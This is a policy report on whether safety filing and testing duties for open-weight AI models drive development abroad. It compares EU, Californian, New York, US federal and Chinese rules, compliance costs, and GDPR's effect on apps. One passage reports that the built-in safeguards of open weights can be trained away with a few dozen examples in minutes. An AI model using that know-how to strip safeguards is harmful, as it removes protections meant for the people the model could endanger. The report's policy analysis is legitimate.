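# Does safety regulation of open AI models move development to less careful jurisdictions?

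## The argument that regulation drives open AI models abroad

Several governments now require developers of advanced AI models to file safety documents, test their models for dangerous abilities, or both, and others are considering it. A common objection is that these requirements move development elsewhere, because developers leave or rivals in countries with looser rules take their place, and that the resulting models still reach everyone but are less carefully built. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which can be copied across borders as easily as any other computer file.

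### What an open-weight model is

The AI models behind chatbots consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model, or "open model" in this report, is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Such a model is not necessarily open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France all publish open-weight models.

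A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users send it requests through a website or a programming interface, and the company can watch the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, update the safeguards or turn the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use its two most capable models. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

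Nobody can recall a model whose weights sit on thousands of private machines. Each copy works without the developer and can be copied again. The safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who has the file can train them away. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. License terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license forbade. A safety duty for open models therefore has to apply mainly before release.

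### The argument in five premises

People usually make the relocation argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five claims, and evidence could defeat any of them.

1. The duties cost enough to change what developers do. This fails if compliance is cheap beside the cost of building a model and developers carry on as before.
2. The affected developers move, or developers elsewhere replace them. This fails if most developers comply where they are, or if the activity lost in the regulated place does not reappear anywhere. The share that does reappear is called leakage.
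3. The places that gain the activity take less care. This fails if developers there test as thoroughly, or if their own governments impose comparable duties.
4. The models made there reach the same users. This fails if people in the regulated country do not adopt the foreign models, or if the rule also covers models from abroad and regulators can enforce it.
5. The harm added exceeds the harm prevented. This fails if filing and testing prevent a good deal, or if the displaced models add little danger to what anyone can already download.

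The conclusion depends on all five premises, so the argument fails for any rule where one of them is clearly false. But proof that one company moved its headquarters would support only part of the second premise and none of the other four.

The second premise covers both relocation and replacement. Relocation can be observed, because staff change countries or a company registers somewhere else. Replacement requires only that a foreign competitor pick up the users. The June shutdown gave critics an example of replacement. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day, and Lawfare presented the release as the market's response. But no laboratory can train a model in a day, so the American order cannot have caused Z.ai to build it, though it may have helped Z.ai find customers. The episode is good evidence that substitutes were ready, but poor evidence that filing or testing duties create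 them, since the order was an export control on closed models.

### Who makes the argument

The most prominent recent version of this argument is a single clause in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on July 24. The signatories ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter gives no evidence that restrictions would drive innovation overseas and does not explain how they would do so. Most of its three pages concern other benefits of open models: lower prices, more competition, customers' control over their own data, and outside scrutiny that may expose flaws.

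The list of signatories grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 at launch, and a later version lists about 270, including Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Once they did, Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to have declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

How far the letter bears on safety duties depends on what its signatories were trying to stop. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly to combat the popularity of Chinese ones. The signatories were responding to that threat. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they reject prohibition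 as the remedy. They also say that openness makes rigorous evaluation possible. A company could agree with all of this and still accept a duty to test its model before release.

Other versions of the argument go further. A Brookings commentary, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), warns that domestic rules penalizing open-weight systems would cede leadership in open models to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order, which kept Anthropic's two models offline for 18 days, gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost. Before the 2026 dispute, OpenAI had told the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of choosing a location for its lighter rules, would favor places with minimal oversight. A commentary from the United Nations University (UNU) comes closer than the letter to the duties at issue here,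 because it links arbitrage to safety audits that developers find too burdensome.

Gomes gives the fullest scholarly version of the argument, which is mainly about users. If a government restricts access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places that auditors can partly see to places they cannot. The supporting evidence comes from prohibitions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show people working around bans. A requirement to file a risk report burdens developers but is not a ban, and Gomes counts evaluation before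 release among the useful safeguards.

Companies have commercial interests on both sides of the dispute. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Companies that sell closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and the White House adviser David Sacks has warned that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they were meant to restrain. These interests don't settle whether the argument's premises are true, but they are a reason to give more weight to what companies do than to what they predict.

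### Who rejects it

The most sustained rejection is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that winning the race adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

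Abiri relies on Stanford's AI Index to judge whether a country's lead in AI lasts. On one public leaderboard, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri also points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public launch, in response to the claim that Chinese competitors work without restraint. Baidu's chatbot Ernie waited roughly six months for its assessment.

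Abiri criticizes the race argument, which is about who is ahead. It overlaps with the relocation argument, which is about where the work happens and how carefully people do it. The evidence on Chinese rules bears directly on the third premise, that the places which gain activity take less care. However, rules can be strict and still leave the dangers at issue here mostly unaddressed. Özcan and colleagues describe the 2023 Chinese measures as concerned mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

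The leaderboard figures weaken the case for racing, but they are also a problem for Abiri's side. If foreign developers can match the leaders within months, they can also replace a developer who stops publishing, which strengthens the second premise.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow firms down, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. By the article's figures, the act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks carried a disproportionate share. So the disagreement over the first premise is about how large the costs of a particular rule are and who bears them.

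Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a middle position. In a July 2026 reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, he opposed a ban on open models but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, with no exemption for open ones. But he added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. This concedes much of the critics' case, because it implies that models from outside a national testing regime would remain a serious problem.

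The jurisdictions that AI development might move to, and how lax their rules are, may also change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets Chinese policy as giving equal emphasis to development and security, with the balance for open models still undecided. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that same summer that could cover open models.

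### How firms play governments against one another

*AI regulation*, a 2025 article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats relocation as a move in a game between governments and companies, whereas the argument tends to present it as something that happens to a country. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market.

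When several governments regulate AI, companies can also exploit the differences between jurisdictions and use one government's leniency to press another for concessions. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral's influence on European rules and technology companies' capture of the Irish privacy regulator. A company can benefit from threatening to leave whether or not it would actually do so, so threats alone are little evidence of how many firms will leave. The model is stylized and doesn't estimate that number either.

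Whether a developer can escape a rule by moving depends on the rule's reach. A production-based rule applies where the work is done, so a developer can escape it by doing the work somewhere else. Moving the laboratory does not help with a market-based rule, which applies where the product is offered. The less regulated destination need not be China. The paper's example of an invitation to move is the American deregulation of January 2025, which might draw companies to the United States.

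Besides complying, a developer can respond to a costly rule in four ways:

- Exit: it shuts down or drops the product because of the rule.
- Market withdrawal: it keeps the product but stops offering it in the regulated place.
- Relocation: it moves the development work, the staff or its legal home to another jurisdiction.
- Closing the weights: it stays where it is but stops publishing the model for download.

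Public debate groups developer exit, market withdrawal and the closing of weights together as "driving innovation away", but they affect safety differently. A developer's exit moves risk abroad only if someone there fills the gap. Withdrawing an open model from a market has little effect if people can still download it from a foreign site. Closing the weights may reduce risk outright, because the developer can still monitor the model and switch it off. A developer can also restrict open release without relocating or any change in law. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, a model cleared for the company's hosted service needs separate approval before open release, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

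### Why compare data protection, fintech and biotech

Filing and testing duties for AI are too recent to have a long record. Abiri draws on three older fields that do.

Data protection law is the closest parallel to a filing mandate, a legal duty to publish or submit documents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to document how they handle personal data, and it covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU. Researchers can therefore compare products and investment before and after it took effect. Such comparisons need care even for data protection. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap far more to shallow capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and rigid labor markets than to digital regulation. Open models also differ from the services that GDPR usually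 covers. Regulators can order a company to change a continuing service, but a developer who has posted a model file may have no European customers or revenue and cannot recall the file.

Financial technology (fintech) is a useful comparison because its firms consist largely of software and staff and can choose where to set up. Britain's financial regulator lets some of them try products under supervision in a "sandbox", which by Abiri's figures cut the time to authorization by 40%. However, the sandbox eases an existing licensing requirement, and firms put up with supervision because they cannot lawfully serve customers without authorization. Publishing model weights generally requires neither a license nor local customers.

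Of the three fields, biotech has the rules closest to an evaluation mandate, a legal duty to test a product or let others test it. Drug makers must show regulators their results before they sell. Abiri reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the period from 2012 to 2022, as the agency gained resources and had to meet fixed deadlines. These figures show that a regulator can work faster, but they exclude the years of trials before review, so they don't show that testing is cheap. A drug maker can also recover the cost of trials from patented sales, while the developer of an open model gives the main product away. And customs officers can stop medicines at the border, while anyone can download a model file. The three fields can therefore help assess the premises about cost and movement, but they are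 a poor guide to how easily an open model developed abroad can get back in.

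## What filing and evaluation rules require and what they cost

The relocation argument assumes that safety duties cost enough to change what developers do. Whether they do depends on what the duties require. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have binding laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing program, and China makes companies register certain AI exports. Most of these are filing requirements. Only the EU's law directly requires developers to test their models, and that requirement applies only to the largest models.

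### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Article 53 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- write technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly;
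- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 adds that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. Some open-weight models don't qualify, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that forbid commercial use or that require very large users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama license does.

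Open models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption and carry the same duties as closed ones. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model poses no such risk. Under Article 55 it must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

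These duties have applied to new models since August 2025 but became enforceable only on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrections, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises companies on the Act, notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Articles 53 to 55 do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

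Most people who modify an open model don't have to follow the rules for providers. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original computing power, and few fine-tuners use anywhere near that much.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions. It must also report critical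 safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

"Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that files nothing breaks the law without facing a fine.

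SB 53 prescribes no particular test, but it makes each large developer's own framework binding. A developer that promises certain tests in its framework and then skips them has violated the statute, so a company could respond by promising little.

The law does not exempt open models. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes publishing weights. Other provisions fit open models less well. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so publishing weights does not violate this requirement. One type of reportable incident is an unauthorized modification of the weights that injures someone, which can hardly happen if the license permits modification. A company that fine-tunes another company's open model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training used that much computing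 power.

The definition of catastrophic risk lets developers disregard dangerous information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is, roughly, any large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore excuse its model's output by pointing to a textbook with similar information, but not by showing that a foreign open model would produce the same thing.

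California's SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature dropped requirements for a full shutdown capability and annual outside audits, duties that began before training, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. The shutdown requirement would have been the hardest for developers of open models to meet. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that shutdown requirements have lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would also have covered anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

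New York similarly softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, uses California's revenue test instead. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

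The remaining provisions are largely California's law with some additions, which are described by Davis Polk (2026), another law firm. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs. A late filing costs $1,000 a day.

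Neither state requires third-party evaluation. Legislators included it in both bills at some stage but later removed it. Illinois may be the exception. According to CSIS, whose account runs to June 2026, the state's recently approved S.B. 315 requires such evaluation. A similar bill in Michigan was far from passing at that time.

### Federal testing in the United States

No federal law requires developers to file safety documents or test frontier models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing before release, but it ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, developers can give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing and also has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

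The administration completed the program's rules in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center is a progressive advocacy group that opposes the administration, but both events happened, and any company planning a release would notice them. Still, both companies sell closed models, so the pressure on them is weak evidence of what the government expects of open ones.

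Open models may fall outside the federal security review. *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026) reports that officials briefed industry on August 4 about rules that call for 30 days of early access from closed developers and leave out open-weight models. This evidence is thin because the article appeared on Forkast, a news site whose byline for Park suggests that a machine wrote it, and it counts Meta among the closed developers although Meta is known for its open models. The article also reports that the administration might change the exclusion as the technology advances. If the report is correct, the federal program gives American developers no reason to take open-weight work abroad, and it might give them a small reason to publish weights to avoid the review.

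### China's registration for open release

China regulated AI services before it regulated the release of weights. The 2023 measures discussed earlier apply to generative AI that companies offer to the public in China. The newer rules concern technology leaving the country.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of exports that are banned or require a license. The proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), was open for comment until November 15, but one part took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The registration covers the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price, but does not include a safety test.

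The draft favors open release. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), by two reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies releasing AI technology as open source will get automatic licenses, nearly as soon as they apply. The controls don't cover technology that is already open. They also don't cover access through a website, app or programming interface, because the technology stays in China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would need a license. The draft also bans some exports outright, including AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

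*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) gives the draft's limits for large models as more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size. Stan relies on a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The account announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release. If that is right, neither company waited more than six days. But the people who run the account have good reason to present the process as painless, and two well-known companies may have had an easier time than an unknown one would.

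ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control how its AI technology spreads but is not trying to stop it. China is the best-known alternative to Western regulation, so it matters to the relocation argument that China now has its own filing mandate for open models, though the mandate does more to protect technology than to check safety.

### Which open models cross the thresholds

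Developers rarely publish their total training compute, but anyone can estimate it. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Many recent open models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these the number of active parameters is the one that counts. Four well-documented open models come out as follows, using their developers' published figures:

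| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

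These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the estimates leave out the later stages of training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that figure instead of the number of active parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold. Mistakes like this are one reason lists of covered models can differ.

It is harder to tell which thresholds newer models cross. TIMEWELL (2026), a company blog and not a strong source, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at about 2.4 trillion. If each developer kept the proportion of active parameters and the amount of data from its earlier model in the table, Kimi K3 would have taken about 8 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU threshold, and Qwen3.8 about 5 × 10^25, well over it. A modest increase in data would put Kimi K3 over the EU threshold too. Both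 models would be well below 10^26 operations but above the 2 trillion parameters in China's draft.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that only a few models had passed the 10^26 threshold as of October 2025, including models from OpenAI and xAI but not DeepSeek's latest. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon, so more models have probably passed it since. But the state laws initially applied to few if any open models, and a developer with an efficient design can stay below the threshold for a long time while its models improve. SB 53 imposes no duties on such a developer, so it gives the developer no reason to leave California.

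### Where each rule applies

Crossing a threshold matters only if the law applies to the developer. A country's production-based rules apply to developers that do their work there, while its market-based rules apply to developers that offer their models there. A developer can escape a market-based rule only by no longer offering the model in that country.

Actual laws don't all fit one side or the other:

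| Rule | When it binds a developer | Lawful way out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It offers the model in the EU, wherever it made the model | Stop offering it there |
| California SB 53 | The text names no place | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | It develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York | Keep all three activities out of the state |
| US voluntary testing | It agrees to take part | Decline |
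| China's export registration | It transfers a listed technology from China to a foreign country | Do the work elsewhere, or keep the technology in China |

The EU's law is the clearest example of a market-based rule. New York's law is based on both market and location, so a company that moves its laboratory to New Jersey is still covered if it keeps serving New Yorkers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where the training or release takes place. Singer and Phillips-Robins read the reporting duty as applying to releases in California, which would make it market-based. In practice, California's attorney general would also need some link between the company and the state to win in court, and many AI companies have one because they are headquartered there.

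China's registration rule applies only to technology that starts in China and ends up abroad. A company must register if the owner or controller of a listed technology becomes a foreign entity, so a Chinese laboratory that sold itself to a foreign buyer to avoid Chinese rules would first have to file under them.

Open weights make the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese laboratory with no office or customers in Europe uploads a model to an American hosting site, and a student in Lyon downloads it. On paper, the EU's AI Act covers this if the laboratory supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act's preamble gives direct downloads as an example of placing a model on the market. If the laboratory clearly stated that it excludes the EU, then under the Commission's guidelines a company that built the model into a product for Europeans would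 take over the provider's duties, but the student could still download the file.

If California's SB 53 applies to the laboratory at all, uploading an open model counts as deployment and requires a transparency report. A court would have to decide whether uploading a model for the whole world counts as deploying it "in New York." China's rule is simpler to apply because the technology crosses the border when the laboratory uploads it, regardless of who downloads it later.

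If someone in another country then copies the file to a second site, the laboratory has not made that copy available and cannot remove it, so none of these laws does much about the people who download it there. Regulators also need something to collect a fine from. The AI Office has leverage over Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, and over Mistral, which is based there, but little over a laboratory with no European business. A market-based rule therefore still reaches developers that move abroad if they earn money in the market, but those that only give files away can escape it by moving.

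### What compliance costs

There are few published estimates of what these duties cost a model developer. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions critics who consider SB 53 unduly burdensome, and Park refers to compliance costs for closed laboratories, but neither gives a figure. The law firms that describe the duties also sell help with meeting them, so they have no incentive to make the duties sound easy. Training costs are better documented and give some sense of scale.

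According to a statement presenting SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the covered companies spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train their most advanced models. Supporters of a bill benefit from stressing how rich its targets are, but other figures are consistent with the claim. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. That estimate excludes salaries, research and failed experiments, and a low number was good publicity for DeepSeek. If cost grows in proportion to computing, DeepSeek's figure implies a cost of about $17 million for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about $170 million for one at the American threshold of 10^26.

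If a developer employed ten specialists at $400,000 each to write the documents and run the tests, and spent another $1 million on outside evaluators, the total would be $5 million, or 3% of the cost of the larger run and 29% of the cost of the smaller one. These staffing and evaluator figures are assumptions to show scale, not estimates from the literature. Both percentages overstate the burden, since a developer spends far more than the price of its final run and can spread the same staff over several models. The difference between the percentages is more reliable, because the EU's testing duties can apply to models that cost a tenth as much as those under the American laws.

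Compliance adds less cost for a company that already does the required work than for one that has never written a safety framework, which bears the full cost. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. Under the law, a developer can also use an existing model description as its transparency report if it contains the required information. The added costs for such a company are mainly legal review and the risk of liability.

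A company that ignored its reputation would rationally spend no more to avoid a penalty than the maximum it could be fined. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, which is 3% of turnover for a company with €500 million and a larger share for a smaller one. SB 1047's maximum of 10% of computing cost would have been $17 million for the $170 million run above. By this measure, even violating the American state laws is cheap, and a company seems unlikely to move a laboratory to avoid them.

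Delay could cost a developer more than the paperwork does. If a developer sells access to a model for a year before replacing it, a 30-day wait takes up about 8% of that year, which amounts to $14 million on a $170 million training run. Documented waits vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release, from June 26 to July 8, before the administration approved a broad launch. Baidu waited about six months for its Chinese security assessment. California requires no wait, because a company may publish its report on the day of release.

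Developers of open models face some burdens other than money and time. They cannot see how people use their models, so they will learn of many incidents late or never. A serious evaluation has to cover what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, which means more testing than a closed model needs. The EU's AI Office can ask the developer of any open model with systemic risk to recall it, but the developer can do little more than delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same. A developer who takes the possibility of a recall seriously therefore has to decide before release whether the weights should be public at all.

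## Exit: when developers shut down or leave a market

A developer who finds a rule too burdensome can respond without moving development elsewhere. They can drop the product altogether (exit) or stop offering it in the regulated jurisdiction (market withdrawal).

Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange in San Francisco, left the New York market in August 2015 without relocating. It stopped serving the state instead of applying for the license that New York had begun to require. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York*, the decision affected "several thousand" clients, and chief executive Jesse Powell said that the whole New York market was not worth the cost of complying. The exit could easily be mistaken for a relocation, and Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, listed Kraken among the companies that "packed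 up and left". But its headquarters were in California before the rule and stayed there afterward.

Kraken's withdrawal is good evidence that the rule's costs changed what a company did, but it is no evidence that the lost activity moved somewhere less careful. Kraken's customers could switch to Coinbase or Circle, which stayed and sought licenses. If they did, the rule moved them to companies under closer supervision.

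### The Google Play study

The largest study of exit concerns the EU's data protection law, GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete list of apps existed, so they built one by looking up every app they knew of, adding the "similar apps" the store suggested, and repeating this until the only unfamiliar suggestions were new releases. Every quarter they recorded whether each app was still available, how many people had rated it and what private data it requested.

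They dated an app's exit to the last quarter in which they saw it. New apps were harder to count, because the researchers often discovered an app several quarters after its launch, and the latest releases had had the least time to turn up. They therefore compared groups of apps at the same age, using a regression of this form:

log N(t,v) = μ(t−v) + η(v) + ε

Here N(t,v) is the number of apps launched in quarter v that the researchers had seen by quarter t. μ accounts for the age of each quarter's group of apps, η captures differences in launches between quarters, and ε is random error. When the researchers replaced η with a single before-and-after term, they estimated that term at −0.639. Since e^−0.639 is 0.528, launches were 47.2% lower after the law than before it.

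Exits rose even more sharply. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a normal quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. Over the year around the law's arrival, 1.4 million apps left, roughly 1.1 million more than usual, and the number available fell by about a third. The researchers also found the same apps missing from the store in the United States and several other non-European countries, so these were exits rather than withdrawals from Europe alone.

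The team also surveyed German app developers in October 2019 and received about 650 usable answers. About 86% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of extra costs. About 14% had taken down at least one app temporarily, 6.5% had deleted at least one for good, and 8.6% had decided not to launch an app they had prepared. One developer wrote that they had removed several small apps to minimize risk because the legal situation was unclear.

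The survey suggests far fewer exits than the store data do. If the 6.5% of respondents who deleted something had an average number of apps and deleted them all, only about 6.5% of respondents' apps would have been deleted, not a third. The survey may understate the losses, because developers who had given up entirely were less likely to answer. Still, the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether developers' reactions to GDPR caused most of the disappearances.

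### How much the lost apps mattered

The apps that left accounted for about 3.3% of all usage, which the researchers estimated from the number of new ratings. Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study, said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022) that the mass exit was "not a big deal" for this reason. He considers the fall in launches the real loss, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. Launches of apps that reached 10,000 installations within the study period fell by 43.7%, nearly as much as launches overall.

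Janßen and colleagues valued the missing apps by modeling how people choose between apps and estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The result depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily one app can replace another. If σ were 1, apps would be perfect substitutes, and users would lose nothing when some disappeared. The researchers estimated σ at 0.361.

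If the missing apps are no better or worse than the rest, surplus in the model is roughly proportional to N^(1−σ), where N is the number of apps. Keeping 52.8% of the apps then preserves about 0.528^0.639, or 66%, of the surplus. The researchers' full calculation, which removes 47.2% of apps at random and averages over 500 draws, gives 68%, a loss of 32%. This long-run figure describes the store after all the apps from before the law have disappeared and smaller groups of new apps have replaced them.

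The estimated loss is smaller under other reasonable assumptions. Launches of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than launches overall, so developers can apparently predict to some extent which apps will succeed, and they drop weaker projects first. Accounting for this reduces the loss to 17.5%. If apps were much easier to replace, with σ at 0.75, the loss would be only about 13% even if apps were removed at random.

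None of these estimates includes the benefits of privacy. The team used other researchers' figures for how much users value privacy to estimate a gain of $1.13 to $11.25 per person a year, compared with a loss of $28.74, though they placed little weight on their dollar estimates. A similar calculation would be less informative for a safety rule, because most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm don't use it.

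### Whether GDPR caused the losses

Janßen and colleagues could find no group of apps unaffected by GDPR to use as a comparison, because the law covers any company that serves people in the EU. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers exited. The exit rates for apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers concluded that the law had effects worldwide, but the same pattern would appear if Google had removed apps worldwide for other reasons.

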